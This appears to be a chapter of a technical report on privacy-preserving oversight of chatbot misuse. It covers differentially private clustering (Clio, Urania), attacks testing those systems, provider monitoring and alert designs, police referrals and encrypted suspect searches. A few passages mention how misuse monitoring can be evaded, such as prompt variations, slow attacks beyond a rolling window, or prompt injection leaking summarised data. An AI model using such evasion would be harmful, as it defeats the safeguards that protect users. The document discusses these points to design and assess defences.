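In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy if its results stay inside a company with good security. Ted objects that Anthropic presented the design as inherently private, which suggests it would be just as safe in other settings. Anthropic has since published the descriptions from the outside studies, so the concession no longer applies to those results.

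### Summaries written from noisy keywords

Urania, the Google system that Knop and Liu describe, does the same job as Clio but with differential privacy. It adds noise wherever it combines information from several conversations (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *URANIA*, 2025).

Like Clio, Urania uses a language model to summarise each conversation and an embedding model to turn the summary into numbers. It first differs from Clio in using private clustering, which adds enough noise that no single conversation can noticeably move a cluster's centre. Ordinary k-means can place a centre directly on one unusual conversation, which reveals that the conversation exists. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small.

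Next, a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs in a cluster, adds noise to every count, and keeps the most frequent keywords. A final model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so the description cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. Under a general rule called post-processing, no calculation on a differentially private answer can make it less private unless the calculation uses the original data again.

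The list of keywords can reveal something too, because a name or an unusual illness might appear on it. A provider can take the list from public data or select it privately. In private selection, a model suggests keywords for every conversation, and Urania keeps only those whose noisy count exceeds a threshold

$$\tau=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon'}\ln\frac{e^{\varepsilon'}+2\delta'-1}{(e^{\varepsilon'}+1)\,\delta'}\right\rceil .$$

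Here ε′ and δ′ are the step's ε and δ divided by the number of keywords allowed per conversation. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and five keywords per conversation, the threshold is 55. A keyword that occurs in only one conversation then has at most a two-in-a-million chance of getting onto the list. A keyword for a new scam has about an even chance once 55 conversations contain it.

### How much detail survives

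Anthropic has not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version without formal privacy guarantees and measured how many of its topics Urania also found. The total ε in the table is the sum of the ε values for the clustering, the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and the keyword list. The cluster sizes and the keyword list each use ε = 1.

| Liu and colleagues' label | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics found |
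|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | None | None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the setting labelled "high privacy" has an ε well above 1, the value Near and Darais call conservative, and it loses more than nine-tenths of the topics. Liu and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to the private clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting and 300 at the strongest. A better keyword list, suggested by a language model, helped somewhat, raising the share of topics found at the "low privacy" setting from 46% to 59%.

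The keyword counts are also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 7 at the strongest setting. Among 200 keywords, at least one that occurs in none of the cluster's conversations will typically reach a noisy count of about 23 by chance, so a real keyword has to occur in more conversations than that to stand out. A cluster of 150 conversations about one scam would probably still get a sensible description, but a cluster of 30 might not.

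Language models that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under Russian language support, but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because the word "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A new kind of misuse could be missed in the same way, which is the problem with fixed categories that clustering was supposed to solve.

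Urania's guarantee also protects each conversation separately, not everything a user wrote, so at a total ε of 5, someone with ten conversations about their illness has a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users and for continually arriving data to future work. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, June 2026) describes the practical difficulties of running Urania on real data.

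### Testing heuristic and formal protection

Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was among the 100 that each system had summarised. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, their attack scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With only 200 runs per system, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the test is weak evidence about either system.

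Annamalai and colleagues' attack is a much harder test. They ran it on a simplified Urania that kept small clusters and had every disease on its keyword list, both of which favour the attacker. Against Clio, the confident attacker was right every time in this test. At ε = 25, Urania reduced this to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models, because noise often put the wrong disease in the description. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time.

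Knop and Liu wrote that Urania's guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data, for example because of prompt injection. The result at ε = 50 shows that this depends on the value of ε. Even at ε = 25, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, since it allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Annamalai and colleagues did measure protection at that setting, but only against one attack, which is the same kind of evidence Anthropic has for Clio. The guarantee would also cover attacks that nobody has thought of only at a much smaller ε, where Urania finds few topics.

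No minimum cluster size is large enough to be safe. In an example from Anthropic's threat model that involves no attacker, the published results for 100 conversations show 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must belong to the category that the minimum size suppressed. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it exposes an identifiable person. Adding noise to all the counts would make the inference uncertain.

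For now, whether to add noise depends on who will see the results. A safety team that already has permission to read flagged conversations gains little from noise that hides small clusters, and strict access controls protect users better there. Results shared with outside researchers or the public need noise, even if the provider can then report only broad topics.

### Which steps could run on secret shares

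Urania's noise does not protect the stored conversations. Liu and colleagues mention MPC as one possible remedy for future work, though some of the system's steps would suit MPC much better than others.

Running a language model on secret-shared text is not yet practical. This is manageable in Urania because the model reads one conversation at a time. The provider's server could run the model right after each chat, as it does with the misuse classifier, then secret-share the results and delete the text. Clio's second model has to read answers from many users together after the clustering, so those answers must stay readable until then. Trusted hardware could hold them, but secret sharing could not protect them while the model reads them.

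Counting keywords is the easiest part to run on secret shares. For each conversation, the server would secret-share a cluster number and up to five keyword numbers. A sample of 250,000 conversations gives 1.25 million rows. Counting them would take about two and a half hours on one pair of cores, even with full malicious security, if the work per row is the same as in the earlier estimate for CoVault. The parties would also need about 330,000 noise values for about 1,700 clusters and 200 keywords. Drawing these jointly would take about three hours at the fastest rate Meisingseth and colleagues measured.

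Private clustering looks feasible too, if the parties publish the noisy centres after each round. Each party can multiply its shares by public numbers without exchanging messages, so computing distances to the centres requires almost no communication. Finding the nearest centre requires much more, because it takes about 400 million comparisons per round. In semi-honest garbled circuits, that would be roughly a terabyte of traffic, by a rough estimate. Publishing the centres also uses some of the privacy budget in every round. The parties could reduce the computation and communication by keeping last month's centres and letting the server assign each new conversation before sharing it, but then a new kind of misuse can't form its own cluster until the parties next update the centres.

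The final description needs no secret sharing, since the noisy keywords are already safe to publish. But the stored shares would be more sensitive than misuse flags. If the computing parties colluded, they would learn the topic and main keywords of every conversation in the sample, including innocent ones.

### From a cluster to a weekly count

When clustering reveals a new scam, the size of the cluster is a poor measure of how common the scam is. Anthropic warns outside researchers that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that one topic can split across several. Clio's instructions also favour descriptions of harm. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation, and "nothing" isn't an allowed answer, the model will report a fault in every one. Anthropic recommends using classifiers to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category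 contains.

A provider can therefore use clustering to decide what to count next. It would build a classifier for the new scam, measure the classifier's error rates, and add a flag to the weekly row. The trend can go back only as far as the oldest conversations the provider still has. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, it can reconstruct about four weeks of history, which may be too little to show whether the scam was already spreading when someone noticed it.

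## Why noisy answers cannot single out a suspect

A weekly count can show the provider that fraud is rising, but the query interface can't identify who is responsible. Differential privacy makes every answer almost as likely whether or not the classifier flagged Alice. This protection is the same whether she is a fraudster or an honest user flagged by mistake.

*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". Like the weekly fraud count, its solution counts the unusual records in a dataset instead of identifying them.

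### The limit on any test

Suppose an investigator looks at the published answers and accuses Alice if they fall in some set $S$. The investigator can choose any set and use any outside knowledge. Let $D$ be the data in which Alice has a flag and $D'$ the same data without it. The detection rate is the chance of accusing her if she has a flag, $\Pr[M(D)\in S]$. The false-alarm rate is the chance of accusing her if she doesn't, $\Pr[M(D')\in S]$. The definition of differential privacy then says directly that

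$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}+\delta .$$

Applying the definition to the answers outside $S$, with the two datasets swapped, gives another limit:

$$1-\text{false-alarm rate}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\text{detection rate})+\delta .$$

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that the converse also holds, so a procedure is differentially private if every possible test obeys these two limits. A provider therefore can't keep the guarantee and also have a test for suspects that beats these limits.

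At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 2.7%. A δ of 10⁻⁸ adds only a millionth of a percentage point. The Laplace noise from the earlier example reaches this limit exactly. Suppose the investigator knows that all other users have 11,797 flags in total, and accuses Alice if the published count exceeds 11,800.9. If she has no flag, the noise must exceed 3.9 for her to be accused, which happens 1% of the time. If she has one, the noise must exceed only 2.9, which happens 2.7% of the time.

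An investigator can catch more fraudsters only by accusing many more innocent people. The table applies both limits to 10 million users, 2,000 of them fraudsters, and assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes and δ is zero.

| Share of fraudsters accused | Fewest innocent users accused, ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 100,000 | 1,800 | 12 |
| 50% | 1.8 million | 34,000 | 230 |
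| 90% | 7.3 million | 61,000 | 410 |

*On Subset Retrieval and Group Testing Problems with Differential Privacy Constraints* (Gonen, Langberg and Sprintson, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which a medical office gives an administrator a list of infected people. In the fraud example with ε = 0.1, the paper's bound implies that a list that misses at most 1,000 fraudsters and includes at most 1,000 innocent people would need a δ of at least 0.39. That is millions of times too high for 10 million users.

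If an investigator thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a suspect is a fraudster, one answer at ε = 1 can raise this to at most about 1 in 3,700. Raising it to 50% would require an ε of at least 9.2, and raising it to 95% would require at least 12.2. An investigator who is already 90% sure could become 96% sure after an answer at ε = 1, but nearly all of that confidence would come from other evidence.

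### Trying to question the interface about one person

An analyst who wants to know whether Alice is flagged might ask how many flagged users have her account name. The true answer is 0 or 1. If the analyst uses a whole privacy budget of ε = 1 on this question, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the best strategy would be to guess that Alice is flagged when the answer is above 0.5, and this guess would be right 70% of the time. For a typical user, an analyst who asks nothing and guesses "not flagged" is right 99.9% of the time.

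The analyst could instead compare the totals with and without Alice, as in the Iceland example. Each question gets half the budget, so each answer has noise of 2.8 and their difference has noise of 4. The analyst is looking for a difference of 1 and would guess correctly only 56% of the time, so subtracting two totals works less well than asking about Alice directly.

Asking the same question 100 times is even less effective than asking it once. Each answer gets an ε of 0.01 and has noise of 141. Averaging the answers reduces the noise to 14, which is still ten times the noise of a single answer that used the whole budget. With Gaussian noise, the average would be only as accurate as that single answer.

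A large privacy budget doesn't stop any of these methods. The table shows how often the analyst guesses correctly when both possibilities are equally likely beforehand.

| Method | Total ε of 1 | Total ε of 10 | Total ε of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about Alice | 70% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Difference between two totals | 56% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| The same question about Alice, 100 times | 51% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

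A provider that allows 100 questions at ε = 1 each is in the last column, even though every answer satisfies ε = 1. The budget also has to cover everyone who sees the answers. If ten analysts each have a budget of 1 and share their results, the total ε can reach 10. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) examines this problem for accounts that query a shared collection of documents. With Gaussian noise, the combined privacy loss grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of colluding accounts.

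Dwork and Roth (2014) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* why refusing to answer suspicious questions is an unreliable defence. A refusal can itself reveal something, and if analysts can phrase questions freely, there may be no general procedure for deciding whether two questions together expose one person. Reusing the saved answer when a question is repeated doesn't work either, because an analyst can reword the question. A short list of permitted questions, as in CoVault's query classes, is safer. The designer can leave account names off the list, though a combination of country, language and joining month may still describe only one user.

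Without a budget, an analyst wouldn't need to start with a particular suspect. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives a proof that if an analyst can ask about every possible set of users and no answer is off by more than $E$, the analyst can reconstruct all but $4E$ of the flags. With errors of at most 10, the analyst would recover all but 40 of 10 million flags. Nobody could ask that many questions, but later attacks need only about as many questions as there are users, as long as most of the errors are well below the square root of the number of users, which is about 3,160 here.

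### Small groups of accounts

The guarantee weakens for a group of accounts, just as a per-conversation guarantee weakens for a user with several conversations. With $k$ accounts the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is again about 148 for five accounts at ε = 1. Any δ also becomes about 86 times as large for these five accounts, by the formula in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021).

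A narrow query can reveal that a fraud ring exists. Suppose a gang uses five accounts for fraud, and the interface lets an analyst count flagged accounts among users in Iceland who joined on a certain day. If the gang's accounts are the only flagged ones in that group, the true count is 5. An analyst who raises an alarm whenever the noisy count exceeds 3.9 will do so for 1% of groups with no flagged accounts, 20% of groups with three, 83% of groups with five, and 99.9% of groups with ten.

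If the answer is 5.3 and Alice owns one of the five accounts, the analyst will probably conclude that she has a flag. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a leak of her data, because the other four accounts would probably have led the analyst to suspect her even if her own flag had been 0 and the true answer 4. The guarantee for each individual therefore holds, but an honest user who happened to join on the same day as four fraudsters could still be wrongly suspected.

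The analyst also has to guess what the accounts have in common. An innocent group may be easier to describe than a gang, which can spread its accounts over several countries and dates. If the hacking classifier wrongly flags five employees of a small security company, a query about their group exposes them as clearly as it would a gang. Spreading the privacy budget over the year protects small groups much better. With weekly noise of 74, a group would need about 150 flagged accounts to raise one week's count by twice the noise.

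### Acting on a trend and opening the records

A provider can act on a noisy count without weakening the guarantee. If fraud appears to be rising in one country, the provider can add checks for new accounts there, train the chatbot to refuse a common scam script, or warn local banks. These decisions use only the published answer, so the post-processing rule covers them. The provider would almost certainly have done the same if Alice's flag had been different.

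The decisions can still affect Alice, because differential privacy allows conclusions about groups. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums rise whether or not that smoker took part. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains why it is a mistake to measure privacy loss by comparing what people believe before and after a release. By that standard, even the general finding about smoking would violate every smoker's privacy.

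Staff who open the records behind the count are using the original data again, so the post-processing rule no longer applies. In a country with 1% of the chatbot's users, about 118 people have a fraud flag in an ordinary week, and about 100 of those flags are false. If staff open all 118 records, whether they read Alice's chats depends entirely on her flag, so δ would have to be 1, as with the leaked bit in DualEx.

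Opening only a random sample of chats offers limited protection. If reviewers read the chats of 400 of the 11,800 flagged users worldwide, each flagged user has a 3.4% chance of selection and unflagged users have none. This requires a δ of at least 0.034, more than three million times the 10⁻⁸ used earlier. The review that checks whether a rise comes from classifier drift has the same effect, so a provider can't claim that its differential privacy guarantee covers what its reviewers learn.

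The provider could hide which users have flags by opening other users' records too, but at ε = 1 it would have to open the records of about 125,000 unflagged users along with the 400 flagged ones. Hiding whether each person has a flag would therefore let reviewers read the conversations of many more people.

### Withdrawing protection from some people

Other definitions protect some people or facts more than others. *DPOAD* (2022) notes that existing work on differentially private anomaly detection relied on relaxed versions of the guarantee. In *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017), a policy function marks each record as sensitive or not, and the guarantee covers only the sensitive ones. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) describes an algorithm of this type that releases each non-sensitive record, unchanged, with probability $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$.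 It withholds the other non-sensitive records so that a missing record doesn't prove that someone is in the sensitive group.

If a chatbot provider treated flagged users' records as non-sensitive, this algorithm would release about 7,500 of those records a week at ε = 1. About 85% would belong to people the classifier had wrongly flagged for fraud.

In *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, Kohli and Blumenstock (2024) instead propose a method that hides small differences between people and leaves large ones visible. They tested it on data from Togo, where the government used phone records in 2020 to decide who should receive emergency cash. Ordinary differential privacy and another standard method would have mistakenly excluded 115,000 to 240,000 more poor people. At the setting they highlight, their method would have excluded about 2,000 more. But its protection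 against an attacker trying to tell likely data from unlikely data was 6.7% on a scale from 0% to 100%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary differential privacy.

This compromise doesn't work for a misuse flag, which has only two values. The method hides the flag if it treats 0 and 1 as similar and reveals it otherwise. Kohli and Blumenstock also prove that the problem with the ordinary version is unavoidable, because a stronger privacy guarantee makes it harder to select the right individuals.

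### Searching for targets while protecting bystanders

In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), Kearns, Roth and colleagues protect the connections between people. They consider an agency that has a network of contacts, such as phone calls, and wants to find a targeted group in it, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection. Everyone else belongs to the protected group. The agency can find out which group a person is in only by investigating them, and it doesn't have the resources to investigate everyone.

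Protected differential privacy requires that changing any one protected person's connections has little effect on the probability of any given list of confirmed targets. It does not hide who the targets are or protect the connections between them.

The Association of American Universities' *Researchers Balance Privacy/Security in Network Analysis* gives an example of the harm that noisy answers should prevent. Betty has a rare disease and sees a specialist in her small town. Her relative Charlie runs another medical practice, which investigators suspect of insurance fraud. They follow Betty's contacts from Charlie's practice to the specialist's and find more fraud there. If they arrest people at both practices, neighbours may realise that Betty, the only link between the two, has the disease. If many innocent people connected the practices, each of them could plausibly deny being the link.

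The search works as follows:

1. Starting from a known target, the agency investigates that person's contacts, beginning with those who have the most links to confirmed targets. Whenever it confirms another target, it adds that person's contacts to the search. It continues until it has investigated every contact of every confirmed target.
2. To find a separate group of targets, it gives everyone it has not yet investigated a closeness score, such as the number of contacts they share with confirmed targets. It adds Laplace noise to each score and investigates people in order, from the highest noisy score down, until it finds a target.
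3. It returns to step 1 with the new target, and repeats the process until it has found $k$ groups.

Step 1 needs no noise because the targets it finds depend only on connections between targets. The agency also investigates protected people, but their connections don't affect who ends up on the list. Step 2 uses protected people's connections, including links like Betty's, so it needs noise. One protected person can change a target's number of shared contacts by at most 1, so the noise can be small. The total privacy loss is $(k-1)\varepsilon$, however many people the agency investigates.

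Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors who had appeared together, and on a larger network of scientists who had co-written papers. Neither dataset contained real targets, so they simulated an infection that spread through each network. They then made some infected people immune to split the targets into separate groups. They used noise with a scale of 20, so each new group added 0.05 to ε.

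When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as a search without noise, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ levelled off at about 1.17. The gap between the two searches was larger when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets. The factor stayed below 2 in all three cases. The search can work, but the simulation deliberately placed the groups close together, which made the network useful for finding them. Real fraud gangs might have no such connections.

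A chatbot provider could try the same method on accounts that share a payment card or a device. Starting with one confirmed fraudster, it would investigate linked accounts and ban the fraudsters it found. The guarantee would limit what outsiders could learn about innocent users' connections from the bans, but it would not protect those users from the investigators who read their chats. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their method can increase this kind of intrusion in exchange for revealing less through the results. An agency that investigates everyone and lists all the targets satisfies their definition with ε = 0, meaning perfect privacy, because it never uses the connections. The same would be true of a provider that read all 10 million users' conversations and banned every fraudster it found.

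Someone also has to decide who loses protection. The AAU article concedes that the algorithm can't determine which traits should make a person a target. Kearns and colleagues assume that an investigation always gives the right answer and that nobody can observe it. They leave open what to do when a person's private data determines whether they are a target. A chatbot provider faces this problem because it identifies fraudsters by what they typed. If the provider uses the classifier to choose targets, most of the people who lose protection will be innocent. If a reviewer reads the conversations before deciding, the user has already lost the privacy that matters most.

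Techdirt's *Algorithm Might Protect Non-Targets Caught In Surveillance* (2016) objects that the method protects bystanders only if investigators choose to use it, and that government agencies have little reason to. It suggests that the algorithm might be more useful for internal investigations by private organisations. A chatbot provider could use it this way, but would have to accept a slower search to protect people who may never learn that it investigated them.

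## Investigating an account: alerts, opened records and legal demands

To stop a particular fraudster, a provider needs a second system alongside the query interface that keeps conversations long enough to examine them and links them to an account. Anthropic and OpenAI both redesigned their systems for business customers in 2026, after concluding that checking one request at a time misses the most serious misuse.

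### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many companies that buy access to AI models had an arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider discards each prompt and response after processing it. Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. It keeps prompts and responses from these models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and checking each request separately would miss the pattern.

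By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The rule changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats. It first applied to two models, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of 9 November.

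Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain documents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that such customers objected only to outsiders reviewing suspicious activity, not to the review itself.

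### Alerts that go to the customer

Anthropic announced a replacement in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. Any flag goes directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

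The alert is called a Safety Case and contains no prompts or responses, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The system entered public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. It works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's still to come. Until a customer can move to the system, Anthropic may let them use the strongest models with ZDR.

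OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated software that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the customer a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. It can act against the account on that basis, but its staff can't open the conversations. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can check its own records and share some of them in an appeal.

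OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper and begin a rollout in September. The white paper has since appeared. OpenAI's developer documentation refers to it and offers the system with either customer-controlled storage or encrypted storage at OpenAI.

| System | Who holds the conversations | Who receives the alert | Who may read a flagged conversation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
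| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the customer's cloud company | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Longer storage for safety investigations and legal duties |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff | Customers must opt in to each protection separately |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer's staff | OpenAI keeps and reviews images that may show child abuse |
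| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI, encrypted | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer's staff | The same images, and any human review the law requires |

OpenAI also reserves a broader exception, which it calls Safety Retention. After giving written notice, it can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer on particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that a classifier has flagged. The promise that nobody at OpenAI reads the content therefore holds only until OpenAI has a serious reason to suspect the customer.

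Sending alerts to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank employee's stolen password, each request may look ordinary, but the bank's security team can quickly check whether the employee was at work. Alerts work worst when the customer is the fraudster, who then learns that something has been detected. OpenAI's version handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal. But that signal is only two words, a category and a severity, and OpenAI's staff have to decide from them whether to close the account.

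Customers also gain more privacy than their employees do. When a bank employee at work asks Claude about a medical problem, the record is kept in the bank's cloud account, and the bank decides who may read it. A business that runs a public chatbot on one of these models likewise holds its users' conversations and decides who may read them.

An attacker might also escape notice by working slowly. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic does not say how long its rolling window is. If it were 30 days, the software would never compare two steps taken 31 days apart.

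### What a small alert reveals

A system with five categories and three severity levels can send only 15 different alerts, so each carries less than four bits of information. But that information is about one known account. An alert such as "fraud, high severity" reveals everything the account's misuse flag would, plus how serious the case is.

Differential privacy rules out account-level alerts that appear only when an account's conversations match a pattern. Adding enough noise to make the alerts private would make them useless. With randomised response at ε = 1, about 27% of innocent accounts would trigger an alert, so a provider with 10,000 business customers would get roughly 2,700 false alerts each time the software checked them all. In their announcements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims differential privacy. Both promise to limit who can read a conversation, but a provider can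 keep that promise and still learn which of its customers are under suspicion.

The promise also depends on the monitoring software. Encryption keys held by the customer protect the stored text, but the software has to read it unencrypted, so anyone who could change the software might make it send out more than a category. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and security incidents among the challenges of such designs in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

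### Referrals to the police

Private Safety Processing doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT on a free or personal paid plan, according to Axios. OpenAI can still read their flagged conversations, and it sometimes passes what it finds to the authorities. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is rising. It also didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these numbers.

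One referral concerned a farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see what the chatbot had just said, which makes it hard to judge whether someone is planning a murder or writing a story.

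In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI did not report a user who later killed eight people. Its systems flagged the user's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, and staff discussed whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but decided there was no credible and imminent threat. The killings took place in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Under the policy it described in April, a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral.

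The staff who made the Tumbler Ridge mistake could already read the conversations, so more access would not have prevented it. The case still shows what reviewers lose when they see only a category and a severity, because they would then have to report every severe alert about violence or none of them. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks one user in 100,000 as a violent threat each week. A service with 10 million users that reported every alert would send the police about 1,300 false reports a quarter, more than six times the number of referrals OpenAI actually made, even though OpenAI has far more users.

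US law requires a provider that finds apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to a national clearinghouse, but does not require the provider to search for it. This is why OpenAI keeps suspected images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the November release of another detection tool and new support for police investigators. A misuse flag can't replace a report to the clearinghouse, because investigators need the image and the account.

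### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

Courts can also demand conversations for reasons unrelated to misuse. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

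The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, which is a question about totals rather than about any particular user. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. The court chose to give the publishers the whole sample, partly because conversations that copy nothing also bear on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. A query interface that answered only approved questions would have faced the same objection. People in a lawsuit want evidence they can examine themselves, and they have little reason to accept a number from their opponent's software.

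The preservation order matters even more for secret-shared records because a court can suspend scheduled deletion, which is the best protection against parties that later collude. A court can also order a company to produce anything in its "possession, custody, or control". If the provider's contract lets it recall the shares from the computing parties it hired, a court might decide that the provider controls them. Using parties in several countries would slow such an order, and the provider can't produce shares that have already been deleted.

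If a customer such as a bank stores its own Claude logs, a legal demand for them would normally go to the bank, which knows what they contain and can fight the demand. Consumers have no such arrangement, so a demand for their chats goes to the provider, and the person who wrote them may never hear of it.

### Finding suspects by comparing encrypted lists

Cryptographers have worked on ways to investigate suspects while revealing as little as possible about everyone else. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) starts from a real case in which the FBI was looking for two bank robbers. Agents obtained records from mobile phone towers near several of the banks and looked for a phone that had been close to more than one robbery. They caught the robbers, but they also received data on about 150,000 other phones.

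Segal and colleagues want such searches to follow public rules whenever they use data about people who aren't suspects. No single agency should be able to run a search alone. The rules should limit how many people a search can expose, require investigators to notify those people after a fixed time, and keep statistics that outsiders can audit. Their protocol then lets several agencies find the names that appear on all the lists without seeing any other name:

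1. The phone company encrypts every number on each list with the keys of all the agencies. This encryption is randomised, so the same number looks different each time it occurs.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of this encryption, adds a layer of a second kind with a temporary secret key, and shuffles the list.
3. When all the agencies have finished, only the second kind is left. It always turns the same number into the same code, so the agencies can count the codes that occur on every list, though they don't yet know whose they are.
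4. If the count is within the limit set in the warrant, each agency removes its temporary layer from the matching codes. If any agency refuses, the names stay hidden.

The second kind of encryption has to give the same result whatever order the agencies work in. It does so by raising a number $x$ to a secret power modulo a prime $p$, because

$$\left(x^{a}\right)^{b}\equiv\left(x^{b}\right)^{a}\equiv x^{ab}\pmod p .$$

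In a small example with the prime 23, an account has the number 5 and two agencies have the secret powers 3 and 7. The first agency turns 5 into 10 (5³ mod 23), and the second turns 10 into 14 (10⁷ mod 23). If the second agency goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14, the same result. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret powers from the codes.

A chatbot provider could use this protocol to look for a gang. Suppose the provider has three lists: 11,800 accounts that the classifier flagged for fraud this week, 900 that paid with cards reported stolen, and 400 that signed up through the same suspicious network. If membership of the lists were unrelated, the first two would share about one innocent account by chance (11,800 × 900 / 10 million). An account would appear on all three in only about one in 24,000 such searches. Five accounts on all three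 lists would therefore be strong evidence of a gang.

Membership in one list is never entirely unrelated to membership in another, though. Someone whose card was stolen may ask the chatbot what to do, and a fraud classifier may well wrongly flag the question as fraud, which puts the victim on two lists. The third list matters because it has no such innocent connection to the other two.

The computation is practical for the provider's three lists, which contain 13,100 entries. *Open, Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Lawful Surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports finding matches among 150,000 encrypted records within ten minutes.

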